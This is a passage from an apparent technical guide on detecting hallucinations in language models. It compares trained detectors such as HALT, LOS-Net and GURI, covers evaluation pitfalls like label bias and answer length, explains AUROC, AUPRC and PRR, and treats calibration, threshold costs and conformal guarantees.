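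HALT's success on unfamiliar tasks depends heavily on which model supplies the probabilities. It scored 0.77 on algorithmic problems with probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, but a detector trained on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.33 on the same answers. On code, HALT scored 0.48 with Llama's probabilities, while averaging the entropy of the alternatives, without a neural network, scored 0.67. Shapiro and colleagues also used examples from all ten kinds of task to choose settings and the threshold, so the six new tasks were not completely unseen.

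Most of these results come from teacher forcing on text that other models had written. On Llama's own answers, HALT had an AUROC of 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries, though it was not trained on any of these datasets.

### Using the written token and its rivals

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) presents LOS-Net, which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network most language models are based on. A transformer can compare any two positions in an answer without passing information through the positions between them.

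Bar-Shalom and colleagues explain why a detector needs the probabilities of other tokens as well as that of the written token. A written token with a probability of 0.1 may be the top choice in a flat distribution, which means the model was uncertain, or an unlikely choice when another token had 0.9. Their detector, LOS-Net, therefore receives the K highest probabilities at each position in descending order, along with the written token's probability and rank. The network has about 1 million parameters and takes roughly 10 microseconds per answer.

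LOS-Net can provably approximate many simple scores, including the mean and the minimum token probability, as closely as desired. Suitable parameters therefore exist, but training may not find them.

The main tests used K = 1,000 and a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. The table averages the results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

| AUROC | HotpotQA | Film reviews | Film roles |
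|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.620 | 0.635 | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.666 | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| Transformer without the rivals' probabilities | 0.682 | 0.876 | 0.719 |
| LOS-Net | 0.728 | 0.927 | 0.748 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.750 |

Adding the probabilities of the other candidate tokens improved the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. Using a long candidate list mattered less. On HotpotQA with Mistral, LOS-Net reached an AUROC of 0.718 with ten candidates and 0.729 with 1,000.

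The largest gain over simple scores was on film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. With only two possible verdicts, a trained detector may be able to succeed without measuring uncertainty. If the model wrongly calls many reviews negative, and "negative" tends to come with a recognizable pattern of probabilities, the detector can learn to flag that verdict as likely to be wrong. This would help with film reviews but not with other tasks.

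Neither LOS-Net nor HALT did better in every comparison. When Shapiro and colleagues trained their own version of LOS-Net on HALT's data with 20 candidates, it scored 0.613, compared with 0.670 for HALT. LOS-Net did better when it had been trained on the dataset used for testing. Its AUROC on film roles was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for HALT, which had not been trained on that dataset.

### Adding the words behind the numbers

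All these detectors discard the candidate words, so they can't distinguish two answers with identical probabilities. GURI, which Goldshtein and colleagues published in October 2026, adds token identities to LOS-Net's design.

GURI takes ten candidates per position and splits each into pieces using the tokenizer of one fixed model, Phi-4-mini, so that a word gets the same representation whichever model it came from. Each piece has a fixed vector of 3,072 random numbers. GURI averages the vectors of a candidate's pieces, and a small network combines this average with the candidate's log-probability into one number. LOS-Net's transformer then processes these numbers for the whole answer.

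Goldshtein and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset, usually on 8,000 labelled answers, and used about 2,000 more to decide when to stop training. The first three rows show averages across Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B. The simple score is the mean, minimum or maximum token probability or log-probability, whichever did best on the validation answers.

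| AUROC | Simple score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.825 |
| Natural Questions, with a passage | 0.559 | 0.648 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.799 |
| **Average for the open models** | 0.602 | 0.721 | 0.791 |
| **Average for GPT-4.1** | – | 0.674 | 0.718 |

GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine combinations of open model and dataset. With GPT-4.1, it gained 0.06 on HotpotQA and 0.08 on Natural Questions but lost slightly on TriviaQA. The GPT-4.1 results are a better guide for users of a commercial interface, because with the open models the researchers rescaled the log-probabilities using statistics from the full vocabulary. An interface that returns only a short list of log-probabilities doesn't provide those statistics.

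### Whether GURI uses meaning

Random vectors gave GURI a higher average AUROC than vectors from a trained language model in all nine combinations, by 0.002 to 0.032, though Goldshtein and colleagues had expected the opposite.

A likely reason is that random vectors make tokens easy to tell apart. Two random vectors with 3,072 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the network can learn a separate response to each common token. Trained vectors for related words are similar, which makes it harder for the network to respond to them differently.

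With random vectors, GURI could learn which words are synonyms only from answers labelled right or wrong, and 8,000 answers contain few examples of any particular pair of synonyms. GURI also reduces each candidate to a single number before the transformer compares it with the others, and a single number can represent little about how two meanings are related. A version that kept a full vector for each candidate did not consistently do better. GURI therefore more likely learned which tokens tend to accompany errors, such as a general word or the start of a hedge when a model hasn't learned a name.

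Another experiment suggests that part of GURI's advantage comes from the text of the answer itself. The researchers retrained GURI with only the identities of the written tokens, and then with only those of the unwritten alternatives. The version trained on the alternatives did as well as the full detector or slightly better. The version trained on the written tokens scored 0.005 to 0.03 below the full detector but still beat LOS-Net.

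The labels may have contributed to this. A program marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer, so it marked most refusals as hallucinations. GURI can learn the words that begin a refusal, while LOS-Net has to recognize a refusal from its token probabilities. The open models also had to continue for 100 tokens even if they had finished answering, and both the detector and the labelling program used the extra text. It's unclear how much of GURI's lead came from either problem.

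The comparison between random and trained vectors has limits too. Goldshtein and colleagues scaled the random vectors to the same length but didn't scale the trained ones, and tried only one set of random vectors. Words that share a piece also have partly similar vectors, so GURI can still use similarities in spelling.

### Moving a detector to another model or task

A trained detector is most useful if it still works when the model or the questions change. Goldshtein and colleagues tested this by applying each detector to other models and datasets without retraining. For the simple score, they used labelled answers from the new setting to choose the formula.

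| Change between training and testing (AUROC) | Simple score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and model | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| To or from questions with a passage | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| To or from questions with a passage, and model | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

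GURI transferred between models much better than LOS-Net. It beat the simple score in 17 of 18 cases, while LOS-Net did so in seven. In the one exception, a GURI detector trained on Ministral's answers to HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.50 on Llama's answers. Goldshtein and colleagues could not explain this failure.

HotpotQA and TriviaQA both required the models to answer from memory, and detectors trained on one kept some of their advantage on the other. But both detectors performed close to chance when they were trained on these questions and tested on ones with a supplied passage, or the reverse. Hallucination may look different in the two settings. A model answering from memory may spread its probability over names it has only partly learned, while a model given a passage may copy the wrong name and assign it a high probability.

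HALT also transfers poorly between models. When a detector trained on Llama's probabilities was given Qwen's, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. In the other direction, macro-F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.51, which is no better than random guessing. Shapiro and colleagues therefore recommend training a new detector for each model, which takes minutes on one graphics processor. They trained detectors for eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and macro-F1 ranged from 0.593 to 0.670.

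Further training can make a detector useful on a new model or dataset. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that LOS-Net could not beat simple scores on a new model or dataset without retraining. When they continued its training on labelled answers from the new setting, it did better than a detector trained from scratch in 16 of 18 cases for new models and 16 of 18 for new datasets.

Detectors that use a model's internals can also transfer poorly between models. *ActMap* (2026) describes a detector that uses the activity inside the model. Its AUROC was 0.51 on a model it had not been trained on. It did similarly poorly when moved between two sizes of Qwen3, which share a tokenizer.

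### How many labels a detector needs

These detectors need little computing power, so most of the effort usually goes into labeling the training data. Someone has to judge whether each training answer is correct, and the labels apply only to the model that wrote the answers. If a provider replaces the model, the developer needs new answers and new labels.

A small detector may need far fewer labels than HALT's 60,000. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers to combine several existing uncertainty scores. The classifiers beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and the gains began with as few as 100 labelled answers. Classifiers moved to another dataset in the same domain still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases.

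More flexible detectors have more ways to learn patterns in a dataset that are unrelated to uncertainty. GURI has more than 2 million parameters just for combining tokens with their log-probabilities, and its 8,000 training answers all come from one model and one set of questions. It could learn that a certain topic is difficult, or that a certain phrase usually begins a wrong answer. Its better transfer between models doesn't rule this out, because the questions came from the same dataset.

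Even a threshold can overfit to the dataset used to choose it. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93 percent of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5 percent of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen on domains with many hallucinations flagged far too many common-sense answers, and their F1 score on those answers was only 0.06.

It is safest to start with a score that needs no labels, such as mean token entropy, and add complexity only if it helps on new data. A few hundred labelled answers are enough to try WEPR or a combination of simple scores. HALT, LOS-Net and GURI make more sense for a service with thousands of labelled answers from its own users and a model that rarely changes. In either case, the test answers should come from a later period than the training answers or from a different source, because a detector tested on a random split of one dataset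 can score well by learning that dataset's peculiarities.

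## Testing a detector on labelled answers

A detector's test result can depend as much on the labels as on the detector. In one experiment, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when researchers changed only the method for deciding which answers were false. To interpret a published AUROC, readers need to know who or what labelled the answers and how well a trivial score, such as answer length, did on the same data.

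### Setting up the test

A basic test has four steps:

1. Collect answers that the model wrote to realistic questions, and save their token probabilities.
2. Label each answer as true or false.
3. Compute the detector's score for each answer without using the labels.
4. Measure how well the score ranks false answers above true ones, and do the same for simple baselines, including sequence probability, mean token entropy and the number of tokens.

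*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that computes more than two dozen uncertainty scores, so developers rarely have to program the baselines themselves.

The false answers should be mistakes the model made without being told to. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6 percent on HaluEval, where a model wrote the false answers on request. On two collections of natural hallucinations, the same approach reached only 66 to 69 percent. When a model is told to write something false, its token probabilities would also reflect that instruction.

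Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which their largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so that their annotators would find more hallucinations. This saves labelling time, but the share of false answers in such a collection doesn't show how often the model hallucinates in normal use.

### Precision-recall area and the prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC gives every pair of a false and a correct answer the same weight, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) gives more weight to the answers that look most suspicious. Suppose a reviewer checks answers from most to least uncertain and, at each false answer, records the precision, which is the share of answers checked so far that are false. AUPRC is roughly the average of these values.

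Agnimo and colleagues note that guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of false answers. An AUPRC of 0.40 is therefore good if 10 percent of the answers are false, but worse than guessing if half of them are.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express the difference in two formulas:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − c × average of FPR(t) / S(t)

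The averages are over thresholds t equal to the scores of the false answers. FPR(t) is the share of correct answers that score above t, S(t) is the share of all answers that score above t, and c is the share of answers that are correct. Dividing by S(t) makes a false alarm count more when the detector flags few answers.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the detector, although many researchers prefer AUPRC whenever errors are rare. AUPRC suits a team that can check only the most suspicious answers. It is a poor choice if missed errors would do serious harm, because it gives little weight to false answers with low scores. It can also favor improvements on topics where errors are common over improvements on topics where they are rare.

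The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, comes from a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected, starting with the most uncertain. It compares the area A under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect order:

PRR = (A(detector) − A(random)) / (A(perfect) − A(random))

Malinin and Gales call a detector with a negative PRR "perverse", because it assigns higher uncertainty to good outputs than to bad ones. PRR also works with graded scores, such as a translation score between 0 and 1, whereas AUROC requires a cutoff between good and bad.

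An invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. Two detectors rank the same ten answers from most to least suspicious, and three of the answers are false. Detector A ranks the false ones first, second and tenth, and detector B ranks them third, fourth and sixth.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| PRR, rejecting up to half of the answers | 0.56 | 0.12 |
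| PRR, rejecting up to nine of the ten | −0.10 | 0.57 |

Detector A is better for a reviewer who has time to check two answers, since both will be false. Detector B is better for a service that shows only the four safest answers, since all four are correct.

The PRR results differ because each answer has a large effect on the average when few remain. Detector A's safest-looking answer is false, so accuracy drops to zero when only that answer is left. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at a rejection rate of 50 percent to keep extreme rejection from distorting the result, while Agnimo and colleagues continue to 100 percent, so the two papers' PRRs are not comparable.

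*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes a related measure for giving too much weight to confident errors. It proposes counting undetected errors as a share of all answers instead of only those left after rejection. Malinin and Gales do something similar by replacing each rejected output with a correct one. With yes-or-no labels, their version of PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives both detectors 0.33 and provides no information beyond AUROC.

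### Labels that penalize long answers

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies use software to compare each answer with a reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. The software combines the two:

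F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some tests mark an answer correct if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it once, F1 is 2/(n + 1). "Canberra" therefore scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and falls below both thresholds.

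Wrong answers can also pass. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the number of episodes in a television season. The reference is "24 episodes", and the model's answer, "23 episodes", gets an F1 of 0.5.

Sequence probability falls with length as well, so the test counts many long correct answers as successful detections.

### Random errors and shared bias

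Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when labelling errors make a comparison unfair. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled false that really are false. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score, their result simplifies to

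measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. Both move toward 0.5, but their order stays the same. The same is true for every pair of detectors as long as a + b is greater than 1, although a small test can reverse the order by chance.

When hallucinations are rare, labelling errors can hide much of a detector's ability, even if they are unrelated to its scores. Suppose 10 percent of answers are false, and the labeller mislabels 10 percent of the true answers and 10 percent of the false ones. Half of the answers labelled false are then actually true, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of only 0.65.

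The formula fails if something affects both the labels and the score. Suppose a test has 50 correct and 50 false answers, and half of each group are long. Length has a true AUROC of 0.50, because long answers are no more likely to be false than short ones. If the labelling software marks all 25 long correct answers as false, the measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83. A better detector that ignores length would not get this increase, so its measured AUROC could be lower than that of length.

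Santilli and colleagues tested for this bias with seven labelling methods, four question sets, four models and eight uncertainty scores. The ranking of the scores changed with the labelling method. Counting tokens or characters was competitive under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

Four people also judged each of 450 answers from one of the models. A prompted language model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, matched these human labels best. ROUGE-L recall came next. It doesn't penalize long answers, but it can mark a response correct for listing several answers that include the right one.

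The experiment covered only question answering with models of about 7 billion parameters, which had to reply in complete sentences. Length probably matters less when answers are only one or two words.

### How much the labels changed published scores

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with those of a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer as briefly as possible. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages:

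| | ROUGE labels | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

ROUGE marked only 7.8 percent of these answers correct, compared with 39.0 percent for the judge. Answer length predicted the ROUGE labels better than either uncertainty score, perplexity or semantic entropy. It also predicted the judge's labels better than perplexity did, but much less well than semantic entropy.

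The paper gives the drop in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9 percent, but that is a percentage of the lower figure. As a percentage of the original 0.852, the drop is 31 percent. This drop is also an extreme case. Llama's perplexity had almost the same AUROC on these questions under both kinds of labels (0.709 and 0.700), and on TriviaQA its AUROC was higher under the judge's labels (0.789 compared with 0.733).

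Mistral's AUROC of 0.852 is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, so ROUGE's bias against long answers should have lowered perplexity's AUROC. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that Janiak and colleagues may have reversed any score that did worse than guessing. The paper also gives perplexity an AUPRC of 0.664 under ROUGE labels, which is far below the 0.92 expected from guessing and doesn't fit an AUROC of 0.852. If Janiak and colleagues reversed the score, the high AUROC would mean that answers with low perplexity were more likely to be labelled "false".

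Three people reviewed 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels were better. According to the paper's table, ROUGE had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957 at identifying hallucinations, so about 60 percent of the answers it marked as hallucinated were not. The judge had a precision of 0.736 and the same recall. The paper's text describes ROUGE's precision as high, which contradicts the table.

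These figures don't describe typical answers, because Janiak and colleagues chose cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The matching recalls of 96 percent are also puzzling, because if ROUGE and the judge had disagreed on every case, only one of them would have caught each hallucination.

A researcher can also make a favored score look better by choosing the labelling method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports that perplexity ranked among the three best scores in 13 percent of cases with labels from several model judges, but in 44 percent with the labelling method that favored it most. For the lowest token probability, the share rose from 13 to 50 percent.

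### Using answer length as a control

Length can also be a real sign of error, because a long answer has more places for a mistake. In Agnimo and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, 27 percent of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores.

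A detector is worth using only if it provides information that answer length doesn't. One way to check this is to sort the test answers into groups of similar length and compute the AUROC within each group. When Agnimo and colleagues did this with five groups, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and Claim-Conditioned Probability kept AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral but fell to near or below 0.5 for both Llama models, a difference that wasn't visible in the pooled results.

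### The weaknesses of model judges

Model judges are the most practical substitute for human labels, but their decisions can change with the prompt, the choice of model and random sampling. *Addressing Pitfalls* found that with a single judge, a score's AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04, or a margin of error of about ±0.08. Many published improvements are smaller than this, although the errors partly cancel when two scores are compared on the same labels. Averaging the AUROCs from four different judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten judges helped little further.

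Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both judge and part of the detector. If a model gives a false answer a high P(True), it may also accept that answer as a judge, and the test would count a missed hallucination as a success. Writing style or vocabulary can affect uncertainty scores and may also influence judges.

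Repeating an evaluation with a different judge is a useful check on its results. Agnimo and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with a Qwen model as the judge instead of a Llama model. On long answers, the new judge found fewer hallucinations, but the comparison between uncertainty scores hardly changed.

A judge also depends on the reference answer, and human labels may too. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would produce a wrong label. Tasks that software can check exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests, avoid this problem. But failing a test is a different kind of error from making a false statement about a person or a document.

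### Refusals and separate data for tuning

A model that declines to answer hasn't stated a falsehood, but many tests count refusals as hallucinations. In one such test, by Janiak and colleagues, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included five solved examples. These refusals made up about 27 percent of the answers counted as false. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognizing refusals, as GURI may have done.

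Agnimo and colleagues left refusals out of their test on short factual questions, but counted them as correct on questions about things that don't exist. Each choice suits its task, but the results are hard to compare. For a hallucination detector, the clearest approach is to leave refusals out of the main result and report how many there were.

Testers also need to keep the answers they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final test, because tuning on the test answers inflates the result. A trained detector needs one set of answers for training, another for choosing settings and a third for testing. A simple score needs only the last two, since someone still has to choose its formula and decide whether high values mean more or less risk.

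A random split can put answers to the same prompt in both the training and test sets. RAGTruth contains answers from several models to the same prompt, so Agnimo and colleagues put all answers to a prompt in the same set. Data from another source are a harder test. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that all the detectors they analyzed performed close to random on data unlike their training data.

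A tester can check whether the difference in AUROC between two scores is due to chance by resampling the test answers many times and recomputing the difference each time. Agnimo and colleagues used 1,000 resamples, with the same answers for both scores. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 false answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.07.

### A checklist for published results

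- **Answers:** Did the tested model write them itself, and do the probabilities come from that model?
- **Labels:** Did people check a sample, and does the ranking of detectors hold with another labelling method?
- **Baselines:** Does the detector beat answer length, sequence probability and mean token entropy on the same answers?
- **Length:** Does it still work among answers of similar length?
- **Refusals:** How many were there, and did they count as false, correct or neither?
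- **Measure:** What would guessing score, and if the result is a PRR, how far did the rejection go?
- **Tuning:** Did the researchers choose every setting, including the score's direction, before using the test answers?
- **Margin:** Is the improvement larger than the uncertainty from the sample and the labels?

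## Setting a threshold and reading the score as a probability

A detector can rank answers perfectly and still badly misestimate how likely each one is to be false. Ranking is enough to decide which answers to check first, but deciding whether an answer is worth checking at all also requires an estimate of the probability that it is false and a threshold that reflects how serious mistakes would be.

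### A perfect ranking with misleading probabilities

Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers and 40 false ones, and a detector assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every false one. The detector's AUROC is 1, because every false answer has lower confidence than every correct one. But a confidence of 0.95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of being correct here, since every answer with that score is false.

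A score is calibrated if, among the answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 95 percent are correct, and likewise for every other value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two common ways to measure this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

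ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Here n(m) is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. Lower is better for both. The table compares the detector above with one that gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.60:

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
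|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if false | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The second detector is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because it gives every answer the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration, but for a hallucination detector there is a good case for putting ranking first. A developer could use labelled answers to discover that 0.95 always means "false" for the first detector and then correct its scores, but no correction could help the second.

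Developers usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What training does to calibration

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples, but got much worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Their model trained on human feedback was overconfident until they raised the temperature.

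OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented how training on human feedback affects calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Calibration varied between models from the same company. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93 percent of the time when their average probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time.

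Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of instruction training from that of the chat format, which presents text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and computed the ECE over the probabilities of all four options:

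| ECE | Base model | Instruction-trained, plain prompt | Instruction-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of six models | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The training caused most of the loss of calibration, even though it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same loss in every language it tested.

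Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a partial remedy for the poor calibration of P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. Presenting the answer as the user's suggestion instead of the model's own lowered the ECE by 0.098 on average, but by only 0.002 for the smaller Qwen3 model.

### Calibration over meanings

In a multiple-choice test, a single token can represent the whole answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models that answered in their own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Canberra, the confidence is 0.70. At that confidence, the model is calibrated if its most common answer is right for about 70 percent of questions.

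More than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Instruction-trained models were often overconfident.

Calibration seems to depend on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences between responses.

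Their explanation is that pretraining penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer, so training should remove the error. Training can do this only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Preference training has a different objective and doesn't create the same pressure.

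Writing out reasoning breaks the condition, because the model may not be able to predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Consistent with the theory, base models that reasoned through math problems were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave a different one.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument. They assume that pretraining removes such errors whenever the correction is easy to learn. They also expect the theory to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text favors a wrong answer.

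These results apply to the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The sequence probability of a single answer can still be miscalibrated, because the probability of a meaning is split among its paraphrases. For the instruction-trained models that most people use, neither number is safe to read as the probability of being right without checking it against labelled answers.

Even when used correctly, the word "probability" can cause confusion here, because matching the odds of a random event is a different ability from being right about facts as often as the probabilities suggest. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to act out ten random events. Both models answered "heads" to every coin flip with a probability near 1. GPT-4.1 rolled a 4 every time, with an average probability of 0.96 when the prompt didn't call the die fair,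 although a real die lands on 4 one time in six. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models brought their output probabilities closer to intended distributions like these.

### Fitting a score to observed error rates

A developer can turn almost any score into an estimated probability of error by fitting it to labelled answers that played no part in building the detector. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve:

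P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bs)))

Here s is the uncertainty score, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. Suppose s is the average negative log-probability per token, and the fit gives a = −3 and b = 4. In the invented example about Australia's capital, the false Sydney answer has a score of 0.16, which gives it an estimated 9 percent chance of being false. The true Canberra answer has a score of 0.48, which gives it a 25 percent chance. The fit can be accurate on average and still rank these two answers wrongly, because a rising curve keeps the order of the scores.

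Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose five equally large groups of answers, from least to most uncertain, have error rates of 5, 12, 9, 30 and 45 percent. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns both 10.5 percent. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labelled answers than logistic regression, and in a small sample it can produce steps that reflect only random variation.

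### Why most flagged answers may be correct

A detector's precision is the share of flagged answers that are false. It depends strongly on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are false. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and a detector catches 70 percent of the false answers and wrongly flags 20 percent of the correct ones. It flags 70 false answers and 180 correct ones, so its precision is 70/250, or 28 percent.

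The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| False answers per 1,000 | Flagged answers | Share of flagged answers that are false | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 78% | 27% |
| 100 | 250 | 28% | 4% |
| 20 | 210 | 7% | 0.8% |

The detector is still useful when 100 answers are false, since withholding the flagged answers reduces the error rate from 10 to 4 percent. But a message telling users that a flagged answer is "probably false" would usually be wrong.

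Fitted probabilities depend on the base rate too, which is a problem because labelled collections often contain more false answers than a service produces. If the scores of true answers and the scores of false answers are each distributed as before, the correction is simple:

new odds = fitted odds × (real odds of a false answer / odds in the labelled data)

If half the labelled answers were false but only 10 percent of answers in actual use are, correcting for the difference multiplies the estimated odds of error by 1/9. An estimated probability of error of 0.50 becomes 0.10, and an estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.50.

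### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Bouchard and Chauhan note that the right threshold depends partly on the relative cost of misses and false alarms. Let F be the cost of flagging a correct answer, and M the extra cost of missing a false answer instead of catching it. Flagging an answer with an error probability of p is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a human review costs $2, always reveals whether the answer is true, and prevents a loss of $20 if it is false. F is then $2, and M is $18 because the review that prevents the $20 loss costs $2. The threshold is 2/(2 + 18), or 10 percent, so a service with these costs should review many answers that are probably correct.

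In the base-rate example, reviewing the 250 flagged answers costs $500 and the 30 missed errors cost $600, for a total of $1,100. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $2,000, and so would reviewing none.

A developer can set a threshold without calibrated probabilities by trying every threshold on a set of labelled answers and keeping the one with the lowest total cost, provided errors are about as common in that set as in real use. Calibration becomes more useful when costs vary between questions, because the formula then gives a suitable threshold for each. For example, an answer about a drug dose should be reviewed at a lower probability of error than one about a film title.

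### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a service wants to miss no more than 10 percent of false answers. One method works as follows:

1. Collect 99 answers that are known to be false.
2. Sort them from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new answer that scores at least as high.

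If a new false answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 10 in 100. With n false answers and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score whose position, counting from the lowest, is α(n + 1) rounded down.

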